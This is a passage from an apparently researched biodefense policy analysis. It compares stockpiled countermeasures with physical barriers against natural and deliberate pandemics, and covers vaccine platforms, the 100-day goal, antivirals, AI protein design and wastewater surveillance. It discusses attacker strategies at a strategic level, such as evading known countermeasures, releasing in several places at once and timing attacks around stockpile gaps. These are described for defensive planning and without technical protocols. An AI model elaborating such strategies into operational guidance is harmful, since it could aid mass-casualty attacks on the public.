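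The zero in the table depends on the families being equally deadly. If the four uncovered families would kill only half as many people as the others, an attacker who avoids the stockpile would kill half as many people. Covering the most dangerous families first therefore reduces the death toll even when the attacker chooses an uncovered one.

Substitution changes which measure is the better buy only if attacks make up a large part of the total danger. The lowest estimate for natural pandemics is 400,000 expected deaths a year. At that level, the countermeasures would prevent 192,000 deaths a year, all from natural pandemics. The barrier would prevent 120,000 deaths from natural pandemics plus 30 percent of deaths from attacks. A government that could afford only one measure would therefore save more lives with the barrier only if attacks caused more than 240,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's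 corrected averages, about 50,000 and 200,000 added deaths, are below that threshold even if every attacker can choose freely. A government that could afford both measures would prevent about 64 percent of deaths from natural pandemics and 30 percent from attacks.

### Barriers before vaccines

Snyder-Beattie gives much more weight to attacks, especially the worst ones. He thinks that a good approach to natural threats is to list the kinds of pathogen that might be threatening, rank them by risk and develop countermeasures in that order, but that this approach is ultimately doomed against a determined adversary. Nobody can be confident that such a list is complete, and most lists would have left out mirror bacteria. An adversary may also find a way around the countermeasure for a listed pathogen. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, worked on making plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

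Snyder-Beattie's alternative, the "four pillars", starts from what no pathogen can avoid. It has to enter a human body to do harm, and to cause a catastrophe it has to spread widely, which makes it detectable. The pillars are:

1. protective equipment, mainly respirators for the workers who keep food, water and power flowing
2. "biohardening", which means making homes and workplaces resistant to pathogens, for example with air filters or far-UVC
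3. early detection that does not depend on knowing what to look for
4. medical countermeasures, which scientists develop once they have identified the pathogen.

The first three are meant to save lives and keep industry running until the fourth is ready. Snyder-Beattie thinks a concerted effort could achieve them by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

The physical part of this argument is strong, because a filter catches particles of a given size whatever virus they carry. But an attacker could try to get around barriers too, by looking for a disease that does not spread through the air. Snyder-Beattie answers that air is the weakest point, since wealthy countries have largely stopped waterborne diseases but still suffer respiratory pandemics. An attacker who had to give up on airborne diseases would be left with less deadly options.

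The plan also relies on people wearing the equipment properly. Snyder-Beattie expects them to if infection would almost certainly kill them, but it is less clear that they would for a disease that kills one patient in fifty. Snyder-Beattie calls the plan a hypothesis, and suspects that medical countermeasures could in theory work against any biological weapon.

Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) had set out a similar framework a few years earlier. "Delay" means restricting the knowledge and materials that someone would need to start a pandemic, until good defences exist. "Detect" means using metagenomic sequencing to look for anything that grows exponentially in samples such as wastewater. "Defend" means preventing infection with better protective equipment and germicidal light. The main difference is that Esvelt's framework begins with prevention, while the four pillars are a backup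 for when prevention fails.

Esvelt calls broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals "highly desirable" but considers them unreliable, because most hostile states, and even some unusually competent terrorists, could engineer a pathogen to evade publicly known countermeasures. More than two-thirds of the money requested for one American pandemic plan was for biomedicine, which Esvelt thinks is the wrong balance.

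Esvelt's newest example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. In autumn 2026 a researcher at a plague institute in Siberia died of what Russian authorities called pneumonia of unknown cause. Esvelt thinks there is a real chance that an engineered pathogen was responsible, but says other factors, such as inaccurate reporting and major safety failures, could also explain the case.

Other plans are similar. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), written for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, divides defence into "Delay, Detect, Withstand, and Combat" and cites the four pillars and Esvelt's framework as sources. Esvelt's 2022 paper thanks Snyder-Beattie for discussions. These plans therefore don't independently confirm that barriers should come first. But the American military has moved in a similar direction. According to *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats*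 (Giordano, 2026), Pentagon strategies from 2023 and 2024 call for moving beyond a list of known pathogens and limiting the effects of an attack whatever the agent.

### The case for known viruses

Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, seeks a middle position between people who expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation and biologists who think AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do.

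Kaelber argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. But the tools cannot invent a virus from scratch, and their users still need the materials and services that biologists buy. Kaelber therefore concludes that near-term AI risk resembles the risk from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and that the cornerstone of defence is "the ability to counter pandemics of viruses we already know". Kaelber would add a few measures specific to AI.

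Kaelber takes AI seriously because protein design now succeeds far more often. In 2022 about one computer-designed protein in a thousand bound to its target in the laboratory, and by 2025 the best tools succeeded about half the time. Small teams can now make progress that they couldn't before, and Kaelber expects the necessary team size to keep falling. The same trend helps defenders, and Kaelber thinks these tools are on track to produce cures before they produce harm. In a podcast interview, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), Kaelber again describes the danger as real but not civilisation-ending.

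### What the two sides disagree about

Snyder-Beattie and Kaelber could both accept the arithmetic of the ten families. Their main disagreement is about which row of the table applies to attackers. Suppose some attackers can choose a pathogen from an uncovered family and the rest can make only pathogens from covered families. The six countermeasures then prevent more deaths than the barrier as long as the first group accounts for less than about 63 percent of the expected deaths from attacks. Kaelber's view implies that this share is low, at least for now, while Snyder-Beattie's implies that it is high.

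Kaelber's own description of attackers does not clearly place them in the favourable row, though. It limits them to known viruses, but some known viruses have no vaccine, including HIV, which has been known for more than forty years. Kaelber also grants that AI can help people alter a known virus so that existing drugs no longer work, in which case a stockpile of those drugs might prevent far less than 80 percent of deaths. The conclusion is stronger if countering known viruses includes making new countermeasures quickly. That would favour spare vaccine manufacturing capacity, which can be used for whatever vaccine scientists develop, over a stockpile of finished doses.

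Snyder-Beattie's case assumes attackers can use AI to design a new, working human pathogen, which nobody has publicly done. Scharfman and Strahle nevertheless treat the transmissibility and deadliness of natural pathogens as a likely minimum for engineered ones, because evolution is not an effective way to search for the worst possible pathogen. Their claim seems too strong, because a new design, unlike a virus that has already caused a pandemic, has not been shown to spread among people.

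For lone attackers over the next few years, the evidence supports Kaelber's view. Novices with AI rarely completed even the core tasks in the Active Site trial, and Righetti assumes in the main scenario that attackers copy a known virus. A state programme is closer to the adversary Snyder-Beattie has in mind. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and tried to defeat existing medicines.

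Another difference is that Kaelber writes about near-term risk, while Snyder-Beattie wants defences that will still work after the technology has advanced. Equipment that a government stockpiles now may stay in storage for ten years, and a vaccine programme may take five years to deliver anything. Both purchases therefore have to work against attackers in the 2030s, and neither side has much evidence about them.

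Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, criticizes American strategy for treating natural and deliberate threats as a single problem. In Nabi's view, spending on natural pandemics crowds out work that only an attack requires, such as monitoring suspicious purchases, testing AI design tools before release and attribution (working out who was responsible). Attribution is the clearest example of an investment that the threat of attack adds, since a natural pandemic has no culprit.

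The claim that pandemic spending crowds out work such as AI safety testing is less convincing. Nabi puts American spending on pandemic preparedness at about $20 billion in 2024, and endorses a call for at least $8 million to $10 million a year for the government's AI safety testing. That is about 0.05 percent of the preparedness spending, so a government could pay for the testing without cutting anything else. Nabi gives no example of pandemic spending taking money from such work.

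### Speed, silence and timing

Besides choosing the pathogen, an attacker could start an epidemic in several places, whereas a natural pandemic normally begins in one. While growth is exponential, an epidemic that starts in eight places is three doublings ahead of one that starts in a single place. With a generation time of five days, that is a lead of 15 days when *R* is 2 and between nine and ten days when it is 3. If growth is still exponential when a vaccine arrives, about eight times as many people will already have caught the disease. Containment also becomes harder, because health authorities have to find and isolate cases in many places at once.

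Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, doubt that vaccines could keep up with a pandemic even if it started in only one place. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced in Africa. The American government's self-described "moonshot" goal was to make a vaccine widely available within 130 days. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people.

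Omicron is an imperfect comparison because it spread when many people had stopped taking precautions. A disease that killed a third of its victims would keep far more people at home. Gopal and colleagues reply that some people cannot stay at home. In their "Wildfire" scenario, a highly contagious and lethal disease kills the workers who supply food, water, power and policing, or frightens them into staying away. Society could then collapse even if most people never caught the disease. This is a reason to have protective equipment ready on the first day, however the epidemic started.

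Their other scenario, "Stealth", involves a virus that spreads as easily as COVID-19 but, like HIV, causes serious illness only years later. Doctors rarely sequence the viruses of people with mild colds, so most of humanity could be infected before anyone knew about it. Fast vaccines and stockpiled masks would be of little use because nobody would know to use them. Broad genetic surveillance could still raise the alarm, and air filters that run all the time would slow the spread even if nobody knew about the virus. An alarm might not be enough, since governments would have to impose burdensome measures when nobody was in hospital. No natural virus combines these traits, and an attacker would need the kind of design ability that Kaelber doubts. The scenario is a reason to pay for surveillance, but not a good basis for a whole budget.

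An attacker might also wait for another epidemic or a gap in a stockpile. Gopal and colleagues point out that intelligent adversaries can find and combine weaknesses. A country that keeps its masks in good condition nine years out of ten gets about 90 percent of their value against natural pandemics, but none against an attacker who knows about the tenth year and waits for it. Steady funding is therefore worth more against attacks than the usual cycle of panic and neglect. It is unclear how much more, because this argument assumes a clever attacker, and past bioterrorists have mostly not been very competent.

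### Would visible preparedness deter attacks?

A country that is hard to hurt may be a less attractive target. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) build a national strategy on this idea in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. They argue that threatening to retaliate works poorly against biological attacks because it may be unclear who was responsible and the attackers may not represent a state. They would instead reduce adversaries' confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. They recommend broad genetic surveillance and protective equipment as well as prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families, so they do not choose between Snyder-Beattie's priorities and Kaelber's.

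The logic is that an attacker weighs the expected gain against the cost and the risk of punishment, and preparedness reduces the gain. This works only on people for whom mass death is a means to something else. Esvelt sorts potential attackers by what they want:

| Group | Rough number | Aim | Can others deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful nations | Fewer than 15 | Knowledge | Yes |
| Rogue states | Fewer than 10 | Deterring others | Yes |
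| Extremists | More than 1,000 | Coercion | Somewhat |
| Zealots | More than 1,000 | Mass death | No |

Extremists, in this scheme, want to win concessions through threats, which are less effective against people who are well protected. Zealots want to use the pathogen. Esvelt thinks the only way to deter them is to convince them that every method within their reach will fail, which no country can do at present. Deterrence is therefore most useful against states, which already have their own scientists, and least useful against the apocalyptic groups and lone attackers who account for much of the concern about AI.

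Publicising defences can also help an attacker. In the ten-family example, a government that kept secret which six families its stockpile covered would prevent 48 percent of deaths from an attack by someone who had to guess. Announcing the six might deter an attacker who could make only those, but it would show a more capable attacker that the other four were uncovered. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because regulators approve vaccines in public. A barrier that works against any airborne pathogen largely avoids this dilemma.

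Esvelt cites the American stockpile of smallpox vaccine as a defence that the government has advertised to discourage attacks. No terrorist had used smallpox before the United States built up the stockpile, and none has since, so the example cannot show whether deterrence works. An attacker who is put off may also switch to another weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo did, or choose a less prepared country, from which a contagious disease could still spread to the prepared one.

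Even if deterrence works, it adds little on the central estimates. If AI-enabled attacks would cause 50,000 expected deaths a year, a barrier that prevents 30 percent of those deaths would prevent 15,000. If the barrier also deterred one attack in ten, it would prevent 18,500. The extra 3,500 is small beside the 120,000 deaths a year that the same barrier would prevent in natural pandemics. Deterrence would matter more if a hostile state were seriously considering an attack, a possibility that Righetti's estimates leave out.

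## Would broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals work against an engineered pathogen?

They might, but it depends on how much of the countermeasure scientists settled before anyone had seen the pathogen. A government can invest in four rather different things:

- family-wide vaccines, such as one for all influenza viruses or one for all coronaviruses
- prototype vaccines, each made for one member of a family so that scientists can quickly adapt it to another
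- platforms, which are standard methods for turning a pathogen's genetic sequence into a vaccine, together with spare factories that can use them
- broad-spectrum antivirals.

A family-wide vaccine or an antiviral can be ready on the first day of an outbreak, but an attacker can learn in advance what it does. An attacker has much less to plan around with a vaccine platform, because developers design the vaccine only after the pathogen appears. This also means that the vaccine isn't available when the outbreak begins.

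### Vaccines for a whole family

Ordinary influenza vaccines mainly train the immune system to recognise the head of haemagglutinin, the protein the virus uses to attach to cells. The head changes so quickly that manufacturers update the vaccine every year. The stem beneath it is conserved, meaning it differs little between strains. Most designs for a universal influenza vaccine target the stem or other conserved parts.

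Vaccines that target the conserved parts of influenza viruses have had mixed results so far. In a randomised trial published in 2020, 65 adults received either a placebo or vaccines that joined unfamiliar heads to a familiar stem. The vaccines produced antibodies against the stem that lasted at least 18 months, but the trial was too small to show whether they prevented illness. Another candidate, M-001, combined conserved fragments of several influenza proteins and was tested in more than 12,000 people aged 50 or over. Its developer, BiondVax, reported in 2020 that the vaccine had not reduced influenza illness. One difficulty is that the immune system tends to respond weakly to conserved parts, which is partly why there has been little evolutionary pressure on them to change.

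Broadly protective coronavirus vaccines are further behind. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), an independent review of progress on vaccines, drugs and tests, describes one major funder's work on them as still at the prototype stage.

The current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is caused by Bundibugyo virus, one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in humans. The licensed vaccine, Ervebo, targets a different one. Whether it also protects against Bundibugyo is not yet known, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*. Researchers have been testing this since October 2026 by giving Ervebo to contacts of patients in a trial called Tumaini. Advisers to WHO expect a vaccine made specifically for Bundibugyo to work better.

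Protection from a family-wide vaccine is uncertain even between natural relatives, and more uncertain against an engineered virus, because developers can test the vaccine only against viruses they have. Conserved parts of the virus are still good targets, because changes there usually damage the virus and an attacker needs one that works. But there may be a way around the vaccine that evolution has not found. A family-wide vaccine would probably be most valuable as partial protection in the first months of an outbreak, when nothing better exists.

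### Prototype vaccines

A prototype vaccine can be useful even if it doesn't match the next pathogen, mainly because scientists learn by making it which viral protein to use, what dose people tolerate, and ideally what level of antibodies protects them. For example, researchers knew from earlier work on the MERS coronavirus which protein to put in a COVID-19 vaccine and how to hold it in the right shape.

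The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, has projects on 13 virus families. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that in 2025 a Nipah vaccine entered a Phase 2 trial for the first time, and vaccines for MERS and Lassa fever also reached Phase 2. Phase 1 trials test safety and immune response in a small group, Phase 2 trials test these in more people, and Phase 3 trials test whether the vaccine prevents disease. The Secretariat wants funders to combine such work into a global library of prototypes and data. Later trials are the hardest to fund, particularly when a disease is not spreading.

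CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) describes how much earlier research on the same virus family helped in the current outbreak. At the start, candidate vaccines for Bundibugyo had been through only limited laboratory and animal testing. But more than a decade of work on related viruses had given scientists vaccine designs, blood samples from survivors and some early vaccine material. They still lacked substantial data on Bundibugyo vaccines made with the fastest methods, and they had no quick way to measure whether a vaccine had produced an immune response. Few virus families have been studied as much, so scientists could have less to work from if an unexpected virus came from another family.

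Prototype vaccines help against an engineered pathogen if the changes leave most of the virus family's biology intact. Knowledge of which antibody level protects people is the most likely to stop being reliable. Regulators can sometimes approve a new vaccine because it produces enough antibodies, without waiting to see whether it prevents disease. If someone has altered how the virus interacts with the immune system, the antibody level that used to protect people may no longer do so, and approving a vaccine on that basis would be hard to justify.

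### Platforms and the 100-day goal

Two of the fastest vaccine platforms give the body genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the pathogen. One carries the instructions inside a modified chimpanzee adenovirus, and the other uses messenger RNA (mRNA) packed in tiny particles of fat. For a new disease, scientists change the instructions and keep most of the rest, including much of the manufacturing process, and they can draw on experience from billions of COVID-19 doses.

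With a platform, the government can develop a vaccine after the attacker has chosen a pathogen. In the earlier example of ten equally deadly virus families, vaccines and drugs for six of them prevented 48 percent of deaths in a natural pandemic, but none when a capable attacker knew what the government held. If a platform could produce an 80 percent effective vaccine for any family, but only after half the deaths had occurred, it would prevent 40 percent of deaths in either a natural pandemic or such an attack.

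A real vaccine platform would not work against every pathogen family. Developers have failed for decades to make an effective HIV vaccine even though the virus's full sequence is known, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat notes that no single platform suits every outbreak. An attacker could also release several pathogens, each needing its own vaccine. Even so, spare manufacturing capacity keeps more of its value against an attacker than finished doses do.

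The 100 Days Mission aims to reduce the delay before a vaccine is available. According to CEPI's *Securing the Future*, the goal is a safe, effective vaccine, accessible to everyone, within 100 days of scientists identifying a new pandemic threat. In its February 2026 strategy, CEPI (2026) called this an "operationally achievable reality in the not-too-distant future". The Secretariat was less optimistic a month earlier, saying the target was "not yet achievable in many areas".

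The Bundibugyo outbreak, which WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026, was then a real test of the 100-day target. On day 100, two vaccines designed for the virus were in Phase 1 trials, one an adenovirus vaccine from Oxford University and the Serum Institute of India and the other an mRNA vaccine from Moderna. The Oxford vaccine began efficacy testing on 30 November, day 197, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. Results should arrive in early 2027, so even if the vaccine works, the world will have missed the target by more than four months.

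Design and production were fast. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, and the Serum Institute made Bundibugyo doses for trials within two weeks of receiving the materials. It has since made about 620,000 doses, although no one knows yet whether they work. Most of the delay came from preparing and running trials, and from practical problems that money could have solved beforehand. CEPI had laboratories on standby and activated its networks within three days of the emergency declaration, but the laboratories had trouble moving blood samples across borders because the legal agreements were not in place.

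There are two reasons to expect a better result in some pandemics. Regulators approved Moderna's updated COVID-19 vaccine for the Omicron variant nine weeks after the change of strain, which shows that 100 days is enough when they already know the vaccine well. Efficacy trials also finish faster when more participants are exposed to the virus, so a trial would show whether a vaccine works sooner in a fast pandemic than in an Ebola outbreak in which most people are never exposed. However, a fast pandemic would also leave less time to use that finding.

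### Thirty-three doublings

Suppose infections double every three days and nobody intervenes. One case becomes about 1,000 in 30 days, a million in 60 and a billion in 90. On day 99 the total reaches 2³³, or 8.6 billion, which is more than the world's population, so a vaccine that exactly met the 100-day target would arrive after everyone had been infected.

With a generation time of five days, such an epidemic needs an *R* of about 3.2, which is high but not unheard of. But real epidemics don't follow this curve to the end. The Bundibugyo outbreak has doubled no faster than about once every two weeks on average, even if we assume it started from a single case on the day of the emergency declaration.

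Epidemics slow down partly because they run out of people to infect, but this has surprisingly little effect until near the end. In a simple model where growth slows only as uninfected people become scarce, about half the world has still caught the disease by day 99. Patterns of contact between people slow an epidemic earlier. An infected person's family and colleagues mostly know each other, so there are soon few people nearby left to infect. People with the most contacts also tend to catch the disease early, so later cases infect fewer others. People also change their behaviour when they see others fall ill, with or without government orders.

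These effects may not be strong enough. In *From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera, 2026), CEPI's director of strategy also says that the 100 days start only once someone has "detected and characterized a threat". CEPI estimates that COVID-19 had been spreading for about a month before WHO received a report of it. In the example, infections would double ten times in a month, so the response would begin with about 1,000 infections.

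The table shows what happens if other measures, such as masks, cleaner air and staying at home, start on that day. It leaves out the slowing effects above, except that it caps the total at the world's population.

| Transmission prevented | *R* | Doubling time | Infections 100 days later | Infections 200 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3 days | Most of the world | Most of the world |
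| 37% | 2.0 | 5 days | 1 billion | Most of the world |
| 55% | 1.4 | 10 days | 1 million | 1 billion |

Preventing a little over two-thirds of transmission would stop infections from growing. Below that level, they would still grow, but preventing 55 percent of transmission instead of 37 percent would mean a thousandth as many infections by the time a vaccine arrives at 100 days. If the vaccine takes 200 days, about as long as the Oxford vaccine took just to begin efficacy testing, a billion people would be infected even with 55 percent of transmission prevented.

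A fast vaccine platform helps little against a very fast epidemic unless something else slows the epidemic first, and measures that only slow an epidemic need a vaccine or treatment to follow them. Vaccinating people also takes time. After mass vaccination against COVID-19 began in December 2020, it took about six months to give a billion people their first dose, and a vaccinated person usually needs a couple of weeks to develop good protection.

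### Antivirals

An existing drug could fill part of this gap. Broad-spectrum antivirals work in two main ways. Some block an enzyme that many viruses share. Remdesivir, for example, resembles a building block of RNA and blocks the polymerase, the enzyme that copies a virus's genes. It acts on both coronaviruses and Ebola viruses because their polymerases are similar enough. Other drugs act on the patient's own cells, either strengthening their defences or blocking something that viruses need from them.

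A drug that acts on many viruses may act only weakly on some of them. In a trial with 681 Ebola patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, 53 percent of those who received the broad-spectrum antiviral remdesivir died, compared with about 35 percent of those who received either of two antibody treatments made for that virus. How early patients receive the drug also matters a great deal. Three days of remdesivir reduced hospital admissions by 87 percent among 562 high-risk people with early COVID-19. In WHO's Solidarity trial, among more than 8,000 patients already in hospital, 14.5 percent of those given the drug died, compared with 15.6 percent of those not given it, a difference that could have been due to chance. A stockpile would therefore be much more useful if people could be tested and treated quickly.

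A new trial is comparing the broad antiviral remdesivir with MBP134, an antibody treatment that binds to several Ebola viruses. Bundibugyo patients are receiving one or both, according to a WHO announcement reprinted in allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026). A related study is testing whether the antiviral obeldesivir can prevent the disease in people already exposed. WHO expects the first treatment results in the coming months.

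Drugs that prevent infection could do more to slow an epidemic than drugs that treat it. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports two promising results:

- A single dose of a long-acting influenza drug gave about 76 percent protection over a whole season in a trial of 5,000 adults. The drug, CD388, attaches copies of an older antiviral to part of an antibody, which keeps it in the body for months. It blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that influenza viruses use to spread from cell to cell.
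- A nasal spray reduced COVID-19 infections by 40 percent among adults with cancer. It contains interferon, a natural signal that puts cells on alert against viruses in general.

If 80 percent of people took a drug that reduced their chance of catching and spreading the virus by 76 percent, transmission would fall by about 61 percent. In the example above, the doubling time would lengthen from 3 days to about 16. This estimate is optimistic, because the influenza trial measured illness, not transmission, and nobody has enough doses for most of a population. CD388 would also do nothing against viruses other than influenza.

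Viruses already evolve resistance to drugs that act on viral enzymes, and someone with enough skill might engineer it deliberately. Doctors usually counter natural resistance by combining drugs with different targets. This would also make an attacker's task harder, because the virus would have to escape every drug and still spread. Drugs that act on the host avoid part of this problem because the attacker cannot alter the patient's cells, though a virus might come to depend less on whatever the drug blocks. Their usual drawback is side effects, which people accept more readily when they are seriously ill than when they are healthy and taking a drug to prevent infection.

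For now, the larger problem is that few such drugs exist. The Secretariat describes new antiviral development as stagnant and too focused on COVID-19. It also listed remdesivir among the drugs that had dropped out of development for some priority diseases, partly because outbreaks had faded, but six months later doctors were testing it in an emergency.

### Can AI speed up the defence?

Feldman and Feldman argue in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) that governments should rely less on stopping dangerous designs and more on responding faster than a pathogen can spread. They want AI models that design treatments on demand, laboratories that can screen thousands of candidates in parallel, and factories that can switch to emergency production within days. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy advisory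 group, also calls for investment in AI-assisted discovery of countermeasures.

Designing treatments on demand has become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. A partner company made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their target. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) points out that all five targets were human proteins and that specialist software still handled key steps.

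A success rate of 10.9 percent is lower than the best specialist tools achieve, but high enough to be useful. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares it with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known design tool, though the targets were different. If each design has an independent 10.9 percent chance, 26 designs give a 95 percent chance that at least one attaches. Some targets are much harder. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only 1. If the designs were divided evenly between the targets, the hardest would need about 190 attempts for the same 95 percent chance, which a good laboratory can manage.

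A second experiment may be closer to what defenders would need. OpenAI's models rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that attach to their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached. If an engineered virus escaped an existing antibody, scientists would want to adapt the antibody in a similar way, but that would be harder because the target would have changed.

Attaching to a target is also an early step in developing a treatment. A treatment has to stop the virus, leave healthy tissue alone, remain stable in the body and be safe, and OpenAI has not yet tested its proteins for these properties. Feldman and Feldman gave three leading AI tools 13 well-established cases in which a viral protein attaches to a human one, and the tools missed between four and six of them. They argue from this that software cannot reliably recognise dangerous proteins. These misses are also a reason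 to doubt that software could identify a treatment for an unfamiliar virus without laboratory tests, and Feldman and Feldman call for much faster experiments.

AI could save much less time in designing vaccines than in finding new antivirals and antibodies, where the search for a candidate can take months or years. If people designed a COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours in 2020, even a perfect design tool could have saved no more than that. AI might also choose a better viral protein to target, which could matter more than speed if the pathogen is unusual.

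A computer's prediction is not enough to justify giving either kind of product to millions of people. Trials take time because participants have to develop immunity and researchers have to wait to see who falls ill and whether side effects appear. AI can help plan a trial and analyse its results, but it cannot shorten these waits. A vaccine built on a familiar platform at least starts with a long safety record, which a newly invented protein lacks. Factories also need physical supplies, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that manufacturers in poorer countries already wait a long time for enzymes, fats and disposable equipment. Health workers then have to deliver the doses to people who may not want them.

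Getting a treatment even a week sooner is still worthwhile, because if infections double every three days, only about a fifth as many people will have been infected when it arrives. But AI could probably help more between epidemics, when there is time for the slow steps. Scientists could use it now to design vaccines and antivirals for many virus families and take the best through early safety trials. Kaelber expects AI tools to produce cures before they cause harm, and this is the most plausible way for that to happen, provided someone pays for the trials.

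## Can wastewater surveillance find a pathogen nobody is looking for?

The 100 days in the vaccine target start when scientists identify a threat, so spotting the threat ten days sooner helps as much as making the vaccine ten days faster. Sewage is a useful place to look because infected people often shed traces of a pathogen into it even when they feel well. A machine at a treatment plant typically collects small amounts of sewage over 24 hours, and the mixed sample can represent a million people.

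In 2013 routine sewage tests in Israel showed that poliovirus was spreading, although nobody had fallen ill. Health authorities vaccinated children across the country, and no child developed paralysis. Clinics could not have given that warning, because most polio infections cause no symptoms. However, the laboratories were testing for polio, so the case does not show that wastewater surveillance can find a pathogen nobody is looking for.

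### What a targeted test misses

Most wastewater programmes use PCR, a method that copies one stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but someone has to choose the stretch beforehand, and the test can fail if that stretch changes.

A PCR test can miss a known virus that has mutated at the spot where the test attaches. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*, by Pray, Roguet and colleagues, reports an example from Wisconsin in February 2026, when the state had two unrelated measles cases. A widely used PCR test found one patient's virus in the sewage of an area with about 30,000 residents. It missed the other patient's virus in all eight samples from the local treatment plant because of such a mutation. Fewer than 2 percent of the available sequences of that measles type had the mutation when the developers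 designed the test, but 75 percent did over the next ten months.

Metagenomic sequencing of the city's sewage found five fragments that exactly matched the second patient's virus, but the scientists already knew they were looking for measles. Five fragments of a virus nobody had seen before would have been much harder to recognise.

### From a sample to an alarm

To sequence a sample, a laboratory concentrates the viruses in it, extracts the genetic material and runs it through a machine that reads short fragments, called reads. Very few reads come from human viruses, roughly 1 in 10,000 in a large American network (McLaren, 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). Most of the others come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer pipes.

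A single new virus would account for a much smaller share. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. When 1 percent of the population caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus made up about 1 in 4 million reads in the best of three American studies and 1 in 2.6 billion in the worst. Sewers and laboratory methods differ, and nobody knows exactly which differences matter most.

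If a laboratory sequences the same amount every week, the number of reads it has collected from a new virus is approximately:

reads from the virus = reads per week × share of reads at 1 percent infected × percent infected so far

With a billion reads a week, and 0.1 percent of the population infected so far, the best study's methods would have produced about 24 reads from a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. The worst study's methods would probably have produced none. Grimm and colleagues assumed that a laboratory needs 100 reads to detect a virus, which gives these costs for one site:

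| | Northern California | Southern California | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads needed per week to detect the virus at 1% infected | 430 million | 1.7 billion | 260 billion |
| Yearly cost of detection at 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| Yearly cost of detection at 0.01% | $2.0 million | $7.9 million | Over $1 billion |

Detection at 0.1 percent takes ten times as many reads as detection at 1 percent. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a surveillance project, has reported a price of just under $1,000 per billion read pairs. At that price, the sequencing would cost roughly $220,000 a year with the Northern California methods and $880,000 with the Southern California ones. Viruses that spread through faeces are much easier to find. For one like norovirus, which causes vomiting and diarrhoea, detection at 1 percent costs between $52,000 and $141,000 a year.

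Laboratories can lower the cost by using molecular probes to capture chosen viruses before sequencing. A commercial set of probes for about 40 respiratory viruses cut the cost of detection at 0.01 percent to $69,000 in Northern California and $287,000 in Southern California. But the probes share PCR's weakness, since someone has to choose the viruses. Their effect on a virus outside the set was unpredictable. The estimated share of norovirus, for example, fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other.

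After sequencing, software can look for known pathogens by comparing each read with a library. A week-to-week increase in reads could be a clue to an unknown one. If infections double every three days, they multiply fivefold in a week, so in the example with a billion reads, a new virus might leave 4 reads one week, 19 the next and 97 the week after. But ordinary winter viruses also grow quickly, and 4 reads could be due to chance. A disease that doubles every 30 days grows by only 18 percent a week, and a rainstorm that washes other material into the sewer could hide that increase.

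Signs of engineering are another clue, and they can show up in a single sample. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes software that flags reads that seem to join genetic material from different sources. A second program then reconstructs the sequence around the flagged read. This method has found an engineered cytomegalovirus that nobody had told the software to look for, though this is only one example. The virus turned out to be harmless and to come from vaccine research near one of the sampling sites.

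### Software for unknown threats

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wants algorithms that can detect threats without relying on a library of known sequences. In September 2026 it opened a competition with $999,990 in prizes for algorithms that can detect "known, novel, and unknown biological threats" in metagenomic data, according to its notice, *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026). DHS argues that traditional detection is not sufficient once people can design a threat on a computer instead of finding it in nature or slightly modifying a natural pathogen. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million* (2026) reports that eight teams reached the second stage in November and that the winner will receive up to $450,000.

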